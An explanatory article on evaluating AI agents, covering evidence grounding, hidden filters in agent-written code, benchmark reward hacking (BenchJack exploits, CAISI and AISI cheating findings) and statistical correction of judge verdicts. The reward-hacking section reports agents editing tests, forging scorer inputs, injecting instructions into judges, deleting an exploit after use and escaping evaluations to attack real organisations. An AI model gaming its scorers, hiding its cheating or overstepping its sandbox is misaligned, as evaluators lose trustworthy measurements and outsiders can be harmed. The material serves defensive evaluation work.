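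To measure support, they use a grounding rate. A language model splits each final answer into separate factual claims. For each claim, the scoring system picks out the passages of the agent's evidence that share the most numbers and words with it. A model judge then decides whether those passages are enough to support the claim. Over all answers:

Grounding rate = 100 × (number of supported claims) / (number of claims)

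The table compares VeriGraph with four ordinary code-writing agents. The average covers DSBench and three other benchmarks, with report scores converted to a 100-point scale.

| Agent | DSBench | Average of four benchmarks | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGraph, built on Qwen3-8B | 66.4% | 73.7 | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 73.2 | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 72.0 | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.4% | 71.0 | 72.0% |
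| Qwen3-8B | 38.0% | 62.4 | 59.5% |

VeriGraph's training improved a small model, Qwen3-8B, by 28 points on both DSBench and the grounding rate, compared with an ordinary agent running the same model. The table doesn't show how well the best current agents perform, because newer versions of GPT and Claude have since come out.

The evidence graph may not account for all of that gain. VeriGraph was trained on about 36,000 examples produced with a stronger model, and it could take up to 50 turns, while the ordinary agents could run code only 30 times. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 depends on the benchmark. On DABench, which has 257 questions about single tables, Opus scored 89.5% and VeriGraph 86.0%.

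Jin and colleagues report that VeriGraph's grounding rate is 14 points higher than that of the strongest ordinary agent, meaning Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best average score. VeriGraph's lead over GPT-5.4, the ordinary agent with the best grounding rate, is 9 points.

Even the 9 points are hard to interpret, because the judge reads different evidence for each kind of agent. For an ordinary agent, it searches a log of notes, code and outputs. For VeriGraph, it searches claims already written as complete sentences, and VeriGraph's final answer consists of such claims, so a match is easier to find. Jin and colleagues defend this choice by saying that this is the evidence each agent gives a person to inspect. The grounding rate is therefore a reasonable measure of how easily a reader can find support. But because the judge doesn't run any code, the rate doesn't show that rerunning the code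 would reproduce more of VeriGraph's numbers.

An agent can also have a high grounding rate but perform very poorly. A version of VeriGraph trained without examples of complete analyses grounded 95.0% of its claims but scored only 6.2 on TableBench, a set of questions about single tables. The full version scored 73.6. The grounding rate counts only the claims an agent makes, so leaving out most of what the user asked for doesn't lower it. Evaluators should always report a measure of accuracy with the grounding rate.

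Model judges produced all of these scores. Jin and colleagues checked the judges' consistency by having two models judge the same 50 examples of each kind. The models usually agreed, but this check wouldn't detect a mistake that both make.

### Why rewarding only the final answer weakens the evidence

After learning from examples, VeriGraph goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Jin and colleagues tried two ways of scoring the attempts:

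| Training | Average of four benchmarks | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 70.4 | 85.3% |
| Examples, then a reward for the final answer | 65.4 | 76.5% |
| Examples, then a reward for the answer and the evidence | 73.7 | 87.6% |

Training on the final answer alone left the agent with weaker evidence than it had before this stage. Such a reward can't distinguish a sound analysis from a bad one that happens to reach the right answer. In the warehouse example, an agent that chose A because it has the highest daily demand would be right, but its reasoning would ignore stock and delivery times.

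Jin and colleagues also found that this reward favoured long analyses. The training method gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, so a long attempt influences the model more than an equally correct short one. The agent learns to add redundant steps, each of which is another chance to make an unsupported claim.

The combined reward has three parts. The first, weighted 0.40, is the share of code steps that run without an error. A model judge provides the other two by checking whether each use of `infer` follows from the claims it relies on (0.15) and scoring the final answer (0.35). Running without errors is a low standard, but it gave the agent useful feedback early in training, when most failures came from broken code.

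Training with the answer-only reward raised accuracy on DSBench from 62.4% to 65.5% but lowered the scores for TableBench and open-ended reports. A developer who looked only at DSBench would have thought the training had worked.

### From a raw air-quality file to a finding

VeriGraph needs an agent that has learned to build a graph. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) instead describes a system that records an ordinary agent's session from outside and afterwards links the agent's conclusions to the evidence.

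In the main example, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, received a file of hourly air-quality readings. The user wanted to know the typical daily pattern of the main pollutants and the hour when each one peaked. The agent had to produce a short report, a plot, a table of hourly averages and a table of missing values.

Missing values can easily ruin such an analysis. Suppose a file marks a missing reading with −200, and the three readings for 8 a.m. are 2, 3 and −200. The correct average is 2.5, but a script that treats −200 as a measurement gets −65.

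LEDGER's record contains the following path from the file to the finding:

1. The agent previewed the file, counted the rows, looked at the last ones and checked what software it could use.
2. It planned how to clean and summarise the data. Because the plan comes after the inspection, a reviewer can check whether it suits the format the agent found.
3. It wrote a script and ran it, and the script crashed. The script had called a function for formatting a table, which needed an optional software package that the computer didn't have.
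4. The agent patched the script and ran it again, this time successfully.
5. It opened the report, tables and plot to check them.
6. It stated the daily pattern. LEDGER linked this claim to the report, tables and plot, and linked those to the steps that had produced them.

A reviewer should know about the crash because the agent patched the script in response, after settling on a method. The crash concerned only the formatting of a table, so there is no reason to think it affected the averages. The patches should affect only that formatting too, but if one also changed how the script handles missing values, the averages could be different. Someone who received only the final script and the report would have no reason to check for such a change.

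The records that LEDGER copies from a session are more reliable than the steps and links it builds from them. A program copies the messages, commands and results according to fixed rules. A language model then groups these records into steps and draws links between them, for example that a certain table supports a certain claim. Kim and colleagues warn that the model's choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records available. A reviewer can use the links to find the right place in the record, but should then read the record itself.

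The only evidence that LEDGER helps reviewers is this case and one coding task. Kim and colleagues don't measure whether people find more errors or work faster with it. Tests of such systems are scarce, since Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates a complete chain of evidence.

### Rerunning one number

A reviewer who has the data and code can check directly whether the code produced a reported number:

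1. Choose a number that the conclusion depends on, and find the line of code that calculates it.
2. Copy the source data and the code into a clean environment. Leave out the agent's saved results, because the script might read an old result instead of calculating a new one.
3. Run the code from the beginning and compare the output with the report.
4. Change the data in a way that should change the answer, and run the code again. If 50 more of the reminded subscribers renew, their renewal rate should rise by ten points when the script counts all 500 of them. If the rate stays at 50%, the agent may have typed it into the script.

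The last step can also expose a wrong filter. In the subscriber example, the rate might rise by 12.5 points instead of 10 because the script divides by 400 subscribers instead of 500.

The reviewer needs the original code to check the original number. Repeating the whole agent run instead tests whether the agent would write the same analysis again, and often it won't.

### What AI-scientist systems release

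Outside reviewers can check a data analysis through its execution record only if the developers publish enough material. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examines what is publicly available for "AI scientists", systems that carry out one or more stages of research, from proposing ideas to writing papers.

The survey draws on a search of several databases for work from 2023 to June 2026, plus a few older or related systems added by hand for comparison. Removing duplicates left 125 candidates, of which 35 met the survey's definition. It covers 26 of these, each read in full, and records what each one released. Two of the 26 were a study and a position paper rather than systems, so the percentages cover the other 24.

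| What the developers release or report | Systems out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 (67%) |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |
| Any method of checking that a finding is new | 9 (38%) |

A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, and reusing it lets someone repeat those choices. An execution trace is a log of what the system did. The 38% figure includes systems that release either one, so the share that releases both may be lower.

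With only 24 systems, each one accounts for about four percentage points in each figure. But the result doesn't depend much on which systems are included. Among the 19 systems for AI and machine-learning research, 42% released seeds or traces.

One person coded the systems, and a second independently coded ten of them. They agreed on 90% of the judgements about released material, but on only 60% of those about how developers selected their results. The second coder read only the abstracts, which often don't describe this selection. The figures for code and traces are therefore more reliable than the figure for selection.

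The 83% is the share of systems with released code. Ding and colleagues didn't run any of that code, and nobody knows how many of the 20 systems would still run, let alone reproduce their published results.

### A reproducible result with the wrong filter

In the subscriber example, suppose the script counts a reminded subscriber only if they opened the email. Of the 500 who got a reminder, 400 opened it, and 200 of those renewed. None of the other 100 renewed. The script divides 200 by 400 and gets 50%. The correct rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%, the same as for subscribers who got no reminder.

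Anyone who reruns the script will get 50% again. The number is traceable and reproducible, and the conclusion that the reminder worked is unfounded.

Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, found a similar fault in real agent-written code. They asked a model to write code to select particle collisions that may have produced top quarks and then to plot several quantities. One plot had to show the calculated mass of a top quark on a scale from 100 to 250 GeV, a unit physicists use for particle mass.

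In nine of ten runs, the code also discarded every collision outside that range, although the task didn't request this. These runs kept 1,205 collisions. The tenth run kept 1,777, so the extra filter removed about a third of the data. (The tenth run had a fault of its own, as it left the plot empty.)

A reviewer who repeated the task and accepted the most common answer would have chosen the wrong number. Using a larger model did not help either, because it added the filter in all ten runs.

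### Making hidden assumptions explicit

Hammad and Nojiri built their system to expose choices like this one. After the code has run, a model called the tracer takes each of the user's requirements in turn, finds the code that implements it, and follows the variables back to where they came from. For "at least two photons", for instance, it gives the line that counts the photons and the function that reads them from the file. A second model, the critique, compares the tracer's description with the user's request and lists possible mismatches for a person to review.

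The results with Qwen3-14B varied greatly between faults:

| Fault in the generated code | Runs with the fault | Tracer exposed it | Critique identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured the angle between the wrong objects | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Used the wrong limit when selecting muons | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Used the most energetic jet of a certain kind instead of the closest one | 8 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
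| Treated a plotting range as a filter | 9 of 10 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

(A jet is a spray of particles from a collision.)

The tracer probably missed the extra filter because it starts from the user's requirements, and no requirement mentioned one. A reviewer looking for unwanted filters should start from the code instead, listing every line that removes data and asking who requested it. Having the script print how many rows remain after each filter also helps. In the subscriber example, a drop from 500 to 400 in only one of the two groups would be hard to overlook.

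The tracer also described two combined objects that the code never created in all ten runs of another task. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, didn't make this mistake on the same code.

Hammad and Nojiri then rewrote the top-quark task more precisely, making the range from 100 to 250 GeV a required mass filter. The code now matched the request, but this doesn't show that the model had learned to tell a plotting range from a filter. In ten runs of the new version, Qwen3-32B made none of the three mistakes they were looking for. The smaller model stopped making mistakes about the mass filter and the closest jet, but it used the wrong muon limit in all ten runs and added a different unrequested filter in three.

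The system can also ask the user about up to three ambiguous phrases before it writes any code, offering two readings of each. For the subscriber analysis, it could ask whether "subscribers who got a reminder" includes people who never opened it.

Hammad and Nojiri classified 208 such questions from Qwen3-32B. Only 47 (23%) concerned a choice that the task had left open, and another 11 were useful cautions about the physics. The answers to 143 were already in the task, and the remaining seven offered alternatives that had no basis in it. The unnecessary questions are tolerable when each takes a few seconds to read and a wrong filter can change the result by a third.

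A version without the limit of three questions produced about eight candidates per run and found more of the real ambiguities. In half of its runs on the original top-quark task, it identified an ambiguity that the limited version never did: the task didn't specify which jets count towards one of the requirements. This evidence comes from a handful of particle-physics tasks, and other fields will have different ambiguities.

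### The best of many unreported analyses

An analysis can also mislead when every line of its code is right. Suppose the reminder has no effect, and the agent tests it separately in 20 regions. It uses a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the regions are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The agent is therefore more likely than not to find a region where the reminder seems to have worked. If it reports only that region, a reviewer can trace the number to the source data, rerun the code and find nothing wrong, because the problem is that the report leaves out the other 19 analyses.

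An evidence graph can hide this problem. VeriGraph's final graph contains only what the submitted claims depend on, so the 19 failed tests would appear only in the full log. LEDGER records a whole session, but someone could run ten sessions and submit only the record of the best one.

The harness should therefore save every run, including those that the agent or its user abandoned, and the report should state how many analyses were run and how the reported one was chosen. It is better still to commit to the main comparison before the agent sees the data, for the same reason that an evaluator should write the success condition before a run. In exploratory work, the evaluator can hold back part of the data and test the chosen finding on it only once.

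### When the original researchers read the result

Judging whether a method supports a conclusion usually takes someone who knows the field. A few systems can instead test their conclusions against the outside world. Ding and colleagues found nine systems whose developers reported using the results of one experiment to choose the next. In seven, an internal score or an automatic reviewer guided the choice, and in another, the released material didn't show how the feedback worked. Only CAMEO, a materials-research system that doesn't use a language model, relied on physical measurements at each step.

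In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents unpublished research questions and had people who knew the questions well assess the work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results.

Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and researchers may prefer their own approach to an unfamiliar one. Still, they are well placed to notice a weak comparison or an unjustified conclusion. The questions were also unpublished, so an agent was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Researchers have little time, so it makes sense to have programs rerun the numbers first and leave them to examine the filters, the comparisons and the analyses that the agent left out.

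## Protecting the evaluator from the agent it scores

The program that scored Mei Davis's refund compares the shop's database with a copy prepared in advance. An agent that could open that copy could reproduce the right final state without applying the shop's rules. If it could also edit the copy, it could make the two databases match without issuing a refund. The comparison would still be accurate, but a match would no longer show that the agent had done the task.

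Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the intended task. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, no matter how the agent got the score.

### A flaw, a working exploit and an agent that uses it

Reading a benchmark's code can be enough to find a flaw, but showing that the flaw matters requires a program that exploits it to get a high score. Only records of normal runs can show that ordinary agents exploit the flaw without being told to.

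Those records often lack the necessary detail. *BenchShield* (2026) found that a benchmark's files can reveal the conditions for an exploit before any agent runs. It also found that, for almost all attempts, the usual logs could not show whether an exploit had affected the score. To find out, an evaluator has to add more logging to the harness.

### The Berkeley audits

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, audited popular agent benchmarks twice in 2026. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes the first audit. The team's program solved no tasks but scored 100% on five of the eight benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (questions for general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld.

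For the second audit, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent through three stages:

1. It works out how the benchmark runs and scores tasks, and notes every point where something the agent controls reaches the scorer.
2. It checks the code for eight classes of flaw and records which tasks each flaw affects.
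3. It writes a program that tries to get the highest score without doing the tasks, and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point.

The program can't change the benchmark beforehand, and it can use only information and actions that a model would have in a normal run. The eight classes are:

| Class of flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| No isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the scoring |
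| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs material from the agent as code |
| Instructions to the judge | A model judge may obey text in the agent's answer |
| Weak text matching | The scorer accepts answers that merely contain the right words |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some tasks can earn credit without a real check |
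| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer relies on a log or result that the agent could have forged |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require |

BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten benchmarks, and its programs got near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and WebArena. They scored below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks.

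The number of flaws is a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to exploit. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task, and a single flaw that affects every task can be enough for a near-perfect score. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the tests run in the same container as the agent's patch. The harness restores the project's own test files before the tests run, but other code in the patch can still change the results that the harness reads.

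The 219 flaws are also a model's findings. A working exploit confirms only the flaws it uses, and according to BenchJack's instructions, its scanning programs can raise false alarms.

### Finding and patching, repeatedly

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark. The original exploits almost stopped working, but when BenchJack searched the patched versions, it often found new ones. The table shows six of the ten benchmarks:

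| Benchmark | Tasks still exploitable after one round of patches |
|---|---|
| SkillsBench (coding skills) | 79 of 88 (90%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| NetArena (managing computer networks) | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 171 of 731 (23%) |
| OSWorld | 29 of 369 (8%) |
| WebArena | 52 of 812 (6%) |

Patches cut the rate by more than half on only four benchmarks, AgentBench and the last three in the table. Wang and colleagues say the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the scorer's input came from a different process, user account or container than the agent's. If the agent controls the environment that produces the results, it can usually get around a patch to the scoring code.

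SWE-bench Pro separates the agent from the scorer more strictly than SWE-bench Verified does, and the two benchmarks' results have been used to illustrate the benefit of that separation. However, much of the gap between the results may come from the mix of programming languages. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python tasks, and all 171 exploitable tasks in SWE-bench Pro were among its 266 Python tasks, a rate of 64%.

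Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of patching and searching for exploits on the four benchmarks with better designs. After three rounds, BenchJack, running on Claude Code, could exploit fewer than 10% of tasks on each benchmark, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. A more capable attacker might still find exploits in those two.

### What the audits say about published scores

Wang and colleagues caution that they did not show that frontier models use these exploits in normal evaluations, and that a model might find some of them hard to construct. Even if a program that does nothing useful can score 100%, a model that scores 80% did not necessarily cheat, but the score alone is not enough to rule out cheating.

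IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fixes from the projects' histories. Excluding those answers lowers its score to about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

### What CAISI found in its own evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests AI models. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) reports what CAISI found when it searched its old logs for cheating. The paper defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. The definition doesn't depend on the model's intentions. NIST's *Background* to the study explains that a measurement fails whenever a solution violates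 the evaluator's intent, even if the model didn't understand that intent.

Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without achieving the task's purpose.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Kind | Share of logs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles with a secret string to find) | Found the string or a walkthrough online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
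| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the server without using the intended weakness | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These shares count only cheating that led to a passing score, and they are averages over several models, which can hide large differences between them. According to CAISI's detailed results, all the grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from one model, o4-mini, which cheated successfully on five of 498 tasks, or 1%. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks, so the 4.8% has more to do with those tasks than with any one model.

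Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and none guessed correctly. Some models edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the harness restores them before scoring.

### Why the reported rates differ so much

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts attempts to cheat as well as successes. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested on hacking tasks tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

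Other researchers plant shortcuts in their tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with known loopholes and judged 57.1% of the runs to be reward hacking. Agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BenchShield* counted reward hacking in 314 of its 456 trajectories, but this share of one collection isn't a rate for agents in general.

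Averaging these figures would be a mistake because *BAITBENCH* measures what agents do when a shortcut is available, while CAISI's rates also depend on whether a task has a loophole and whether the agent finds it.

The evidence also conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend. NIST cites a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. But that study used impossible versions of common benchmarks, where cheating was the only way to pass. An evaluator can't assume that a new model will behave like the previous one, and should check the new model's logs.

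### Six defences and their costs

**Separate machines for the agent and the scorer.** The harness copies the agent's work into a clean environment that the agent never touched and scores it there, as Comparator does with Lean proofs. This takes extra computing time for every attempt, and the designer has to specify which files count as the agent's work. Adding the separation later is harder, because shared environments are, in Wang and colleagues' words, "design choices to be undone". The separation is also incomplete for some tasks, such as desktop tasks, which change the state of a whole machine, so the scorer has to read files that the agent could have altered for other reasons.

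Agents shouldn't be able to read reference solutions or scoring code, including any copies in project histories and leftover files. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer in a configuration file. Buntz reports that METR found reward hacking in 100% of runs on certain research tasks where models could see the scoring function. However, secrecy makes a benchmark harder for outsiders to audit, and hidden tests can demand details that an honest agent has no way to know, as in the Pylint task.

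The scorer should treat the agent's answer as untrusted data, reading it in a fixed format and never running it as part of the scoring program. If a model judge reads the answer, the prompt should mark where the agent's text begins and ends, and the scorer should check the verdict against simple rules where possible. A strict format will reject some correct answers, producing false negatives. Software is harder to score safely because the tests have to run the agent's code. The scorer can at least require the test log to show every expected test as passed and none as failed, although a forged log could meet both conditions.

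**Restricted network access.** According to NIST, Scale AI found that scores fell by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. But agents also use the internet for good reasons, such as installing software and reading documentation, so a test without it may underestimate what they can do. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore varies the rules by task. Coding tests run offline, while agents in hacking tests can install software and visit a list of approved sites.

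Open internet access can also put outsiders at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking evaluation in which agents with open internet access and some safety filters switched off took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed the activity on July 28, 2026, from unusual data transfers. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had left a hacking evaluation and broken into Hugging Face. METR's investigation concluded that those agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

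**Adversarial trials before release.** An adversarial trial tests what would happen if the agent controlled each input the scorer reads, whereas the scripted runs described earlier check for mistakes in the success condition. Wang and colleagues provide a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for adversarial trials, but someone has to work through it again after every revision. BenchJack automates the work, although it can be expensive on large benchmarks and can find only what its underlying coding agent can. People could also use it to cheat on public leaderboards, but Wang and colleagues judge that releasing it does more good than harm.

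**Transcript review.** Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that designers can't anticipate every exploit, so someone also has to read what the agents did. Review takes model calls and people's time, and it can delay results. Reviewers also need clear rules. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench didn't require the agent to use the specified weakness, but under the new ones, crashing the server by other means counts as a failure.

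Agents may break a rule even when the prompt states it. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed valid methods reduced reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points. CAISI therefore recommends enforcing the rules. Evaluators can discard runs in which the agent broke them, or add a model judge to the scoring if violations are common.

Finally, CAISI recommends that benchmark designers publish what agents may use. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it learned of the difference only by reading their transcripts.

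### The reviewer can be wrong too

A transcript reviewer is another verifier, with its own false positives and false negatives. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models read each transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat, examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, the original score and the intended solution. Each model gives its reasons, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. The system flags a transcript if the average confidence is at least 5.

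Without this help, the reviewers had trouble telling whether an agent had solved the task, and they flagged legitimate solutions as cheating. CAISI chose to begin with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but never see the cases a reviewer misses.

When cheating is rare, even a good reviewer can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain successful cheating, and a reviewer catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 27 transcripts correctly and about 199 wrongly, so only 12% of its flags will be right. CAISI had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported.

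Confirming the flags doesn't show what the reviewer missed, so CAISI calls its rates lower bounds. AISI went further and tested its reviewer on cheating that people had found by hand. But people probably find the more obvious cheating, so this test may overstate how much a reviewer catches.

A transcript can also mislead. AISI found that models often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning. When it asked them afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. A reviewer may believe an agent's confident account of its own work, as the model judges in the first section did. The harness should also save the log where the agent can't edit it. Wang and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic in which a model deleted its exploit after using it.

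Evaluators can measure how often a reviewer misses cheating by planting shortcuts in tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds shortcuts so that a program can detect with certainty whether an agent used one. Evaluators can then compare the reviewer's verdicts with the program's results, although a planted shortcut may be easier to spot than one that nobody foresaw.

People can instead read a random sample of the transcripts that the reviewer didn't flag, but they would have to read many to rule out a low rate of cheating. If they read 300 and find no cheating, up to 1% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain it, which is a higher rate than CAISI found on Cybench or SWE-bench Verified.

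## Turning verdicts into a measure of progress

The simplest measure of progress is the share of attempts that the verifier accepted. In the invented example of 100 attempts, it accepted 45%, although only 40% had succeeded. A short formula recovers the true success rate from the accepted share and the verifier's two error rates.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

Let p be the true success rate and q the share of all attempts that the verifier accepts. Let s be the share of real successes that the verifier accepts (one minus the false negative rate), and f the false positive rate.

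Accepted attempts are either real successes, which make up s·p of the total, or failures that got through, which make up f·(1 − p). So:

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Multiplying out gives q = f + p·(s − f), and solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, s is 0.90 and f is 0.15, so p = (0.45 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.40, which is the true rate.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. The correction can't work if s equals f, because the verifier then accepts good and bad attempts equally often.

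### Two scores for the same agent

WebVoyager's judge gave the web agent Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%, and the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9% for the same runs. The table shows both scores after correction for the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured against human labels on 106 runs from Online-Mind2Web.

| Judge | q | s | f | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 0.746 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.146 / 0.28 ≈ 0.52 |
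| Universal Verifier | 0.379 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.299 / 0.61 ≈ 0.49 |

The correction shrinks the gap from 37 points to about three. But the error rates come from a different set of tasks, so the result only illustrates the method, and the close match is partly luck. With the error rates from the internal set of 140 runs, the corrected scores are 55% for the Universal Verifier and 95% for the older judge.

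The older judge's result is less stable because the formula divides by s − f, which is only 0.28 for that judge. If its actual false positive rate were 0.65 instead of 0.60, the corrected score would fall from 52% to 42%. The same increase in the Universal Verifier's false positive rate would lower its result by only about five points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting s − f, known as Youden's J, alongside any corrected score.

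Small samples add more uncertainty. Each judge's value of s depends on only about 17 runs, because the rest of the 106 labelled runs had failed. Allowing for chance in all three inputs gives a 95% range of roughly 35–80% for the Universal Verifier and about 20% to beyond 100% for the older judge.

The corrected rate also depends on which human labels are used. The Universal Verifier rejected 62% of the runs that annotators called successful before seeing its reasons, so s was 0.38 on those labels. Since q is 0.379, the corrected rate would be almost 100%. That isn't credible for Fara-7B, which suggests that those error rates don't carry over to WebVoyager.

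*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to account for uncertainty in s and f. The researchers tested a classifier on 70 similar and 94 dissimilar pairs of review items. In each of 10,000 rounds, they resampled the papers under review, drew new values of s and f consistent with those small tests, and applied the formula. They then reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. This method still assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same for all the pairs it judges.

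### When the correction gives an impossible answer

The corrected rate lies between 0 and 100% only if q lies between f and s. Correcting GPT-5's WebVoyager scores of 90.6% and 71.0% with the Online-Mind2Web error rates gives 109% and 103%. Both are impossible, so at least some of the error rates must be wrong for these runs.

Other researchers have run into the same problem:

- In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected values came out above 100%. For 28 of them, even the lower end of the confidence interval was above 100%.
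- In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate rested on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates that used it fell below zero.
- *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no faults in a batch of transactions, although people confirmed 23. With nothing flagged, the formula gives a fault rate of zero or less.

Rounding 109% down to 100% would hide the evidence that the error rates don't fit. It is better to publish the raw score and label more runs.

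### Why each model needs its own error rates

Measuring a judge's errors on only one model's runs reduces labelling costs, but using those error rates to correct every model's score gives wrong results if the judge misses some models' mistakes more often than others'. Rosset and colleagues treated the Universal Verifier's verdicts as the truth and found that WebVoyager's judge had a false positive rate of 0.60 for Fara-7B and 0.72 for GPT-5. Correcting GPT-5's score with Fara-7B's error rates gives 78%, compared with 71% from the Universal Verifier. This would widen the gap between the two agents from 33 points to 41.

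The correction can reverse a ranking. Fiedler compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with known answers. On the biology questions, one judge's s − f was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

Fiedler also tested PPI++, a method that starts from human labels for each model:

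Estimate = labelled success rate + λ × (acceptance rate on all runs − acceptance rate on labelled runs)

Here λ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance of the estimate. Suppose people label 100 runs and find that 50% succeeded. The judge accepts 70% of those runs and 72% of the full set, which suggests that the full set is slightly easier. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 51%. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was weak. However, it requires people to label runs from every model.

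### A small error rate when successes are rare

When an agent rarely succeeds, many of a verifier's acceptances can be wrong even though the overall success rate looks accurate. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts with p = 3%, s = 0.7 and f = 1%:

- Of the 300 real successes, the verifier accepts 210.
- Of the 9,700 failures, it accepts 97.

So 97 of the 307 accepted results are false. The observed success rate is 3.07%, close to the true 3%, because the 97 false acceptances nearly cancel the 90 missed successes. The score could therefore be accurate enough for a leaderboard, but anyone using the accepted results would find about a third of them wrong.

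### Repeated attempts

Many systems retry a task until the verifier accepts a result. If the agent can't do the task at all, each retry is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake. With f = 1%, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 50 independent failed attempts is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a system that makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted results at random. In the notation used here, it is:

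Chance of submitting a correct result = (s·p / q) × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

The first part is the share of accepted results that are correct, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts anything. As N grows, the second part approaches 1, but the first doesn't change. More attempts therefore can't raise the success rate above the share of acceptances that are correct. If the agent has a 3% chance on every attempt and the verifier is the one in the last example, the results are:

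| Attempts | At least one attempt is correct | The system submits a correct result | The system submits a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% | 8% |
| 50 | 78% | 54% | 25% |
| No limit | 100% | 68% | 32% |

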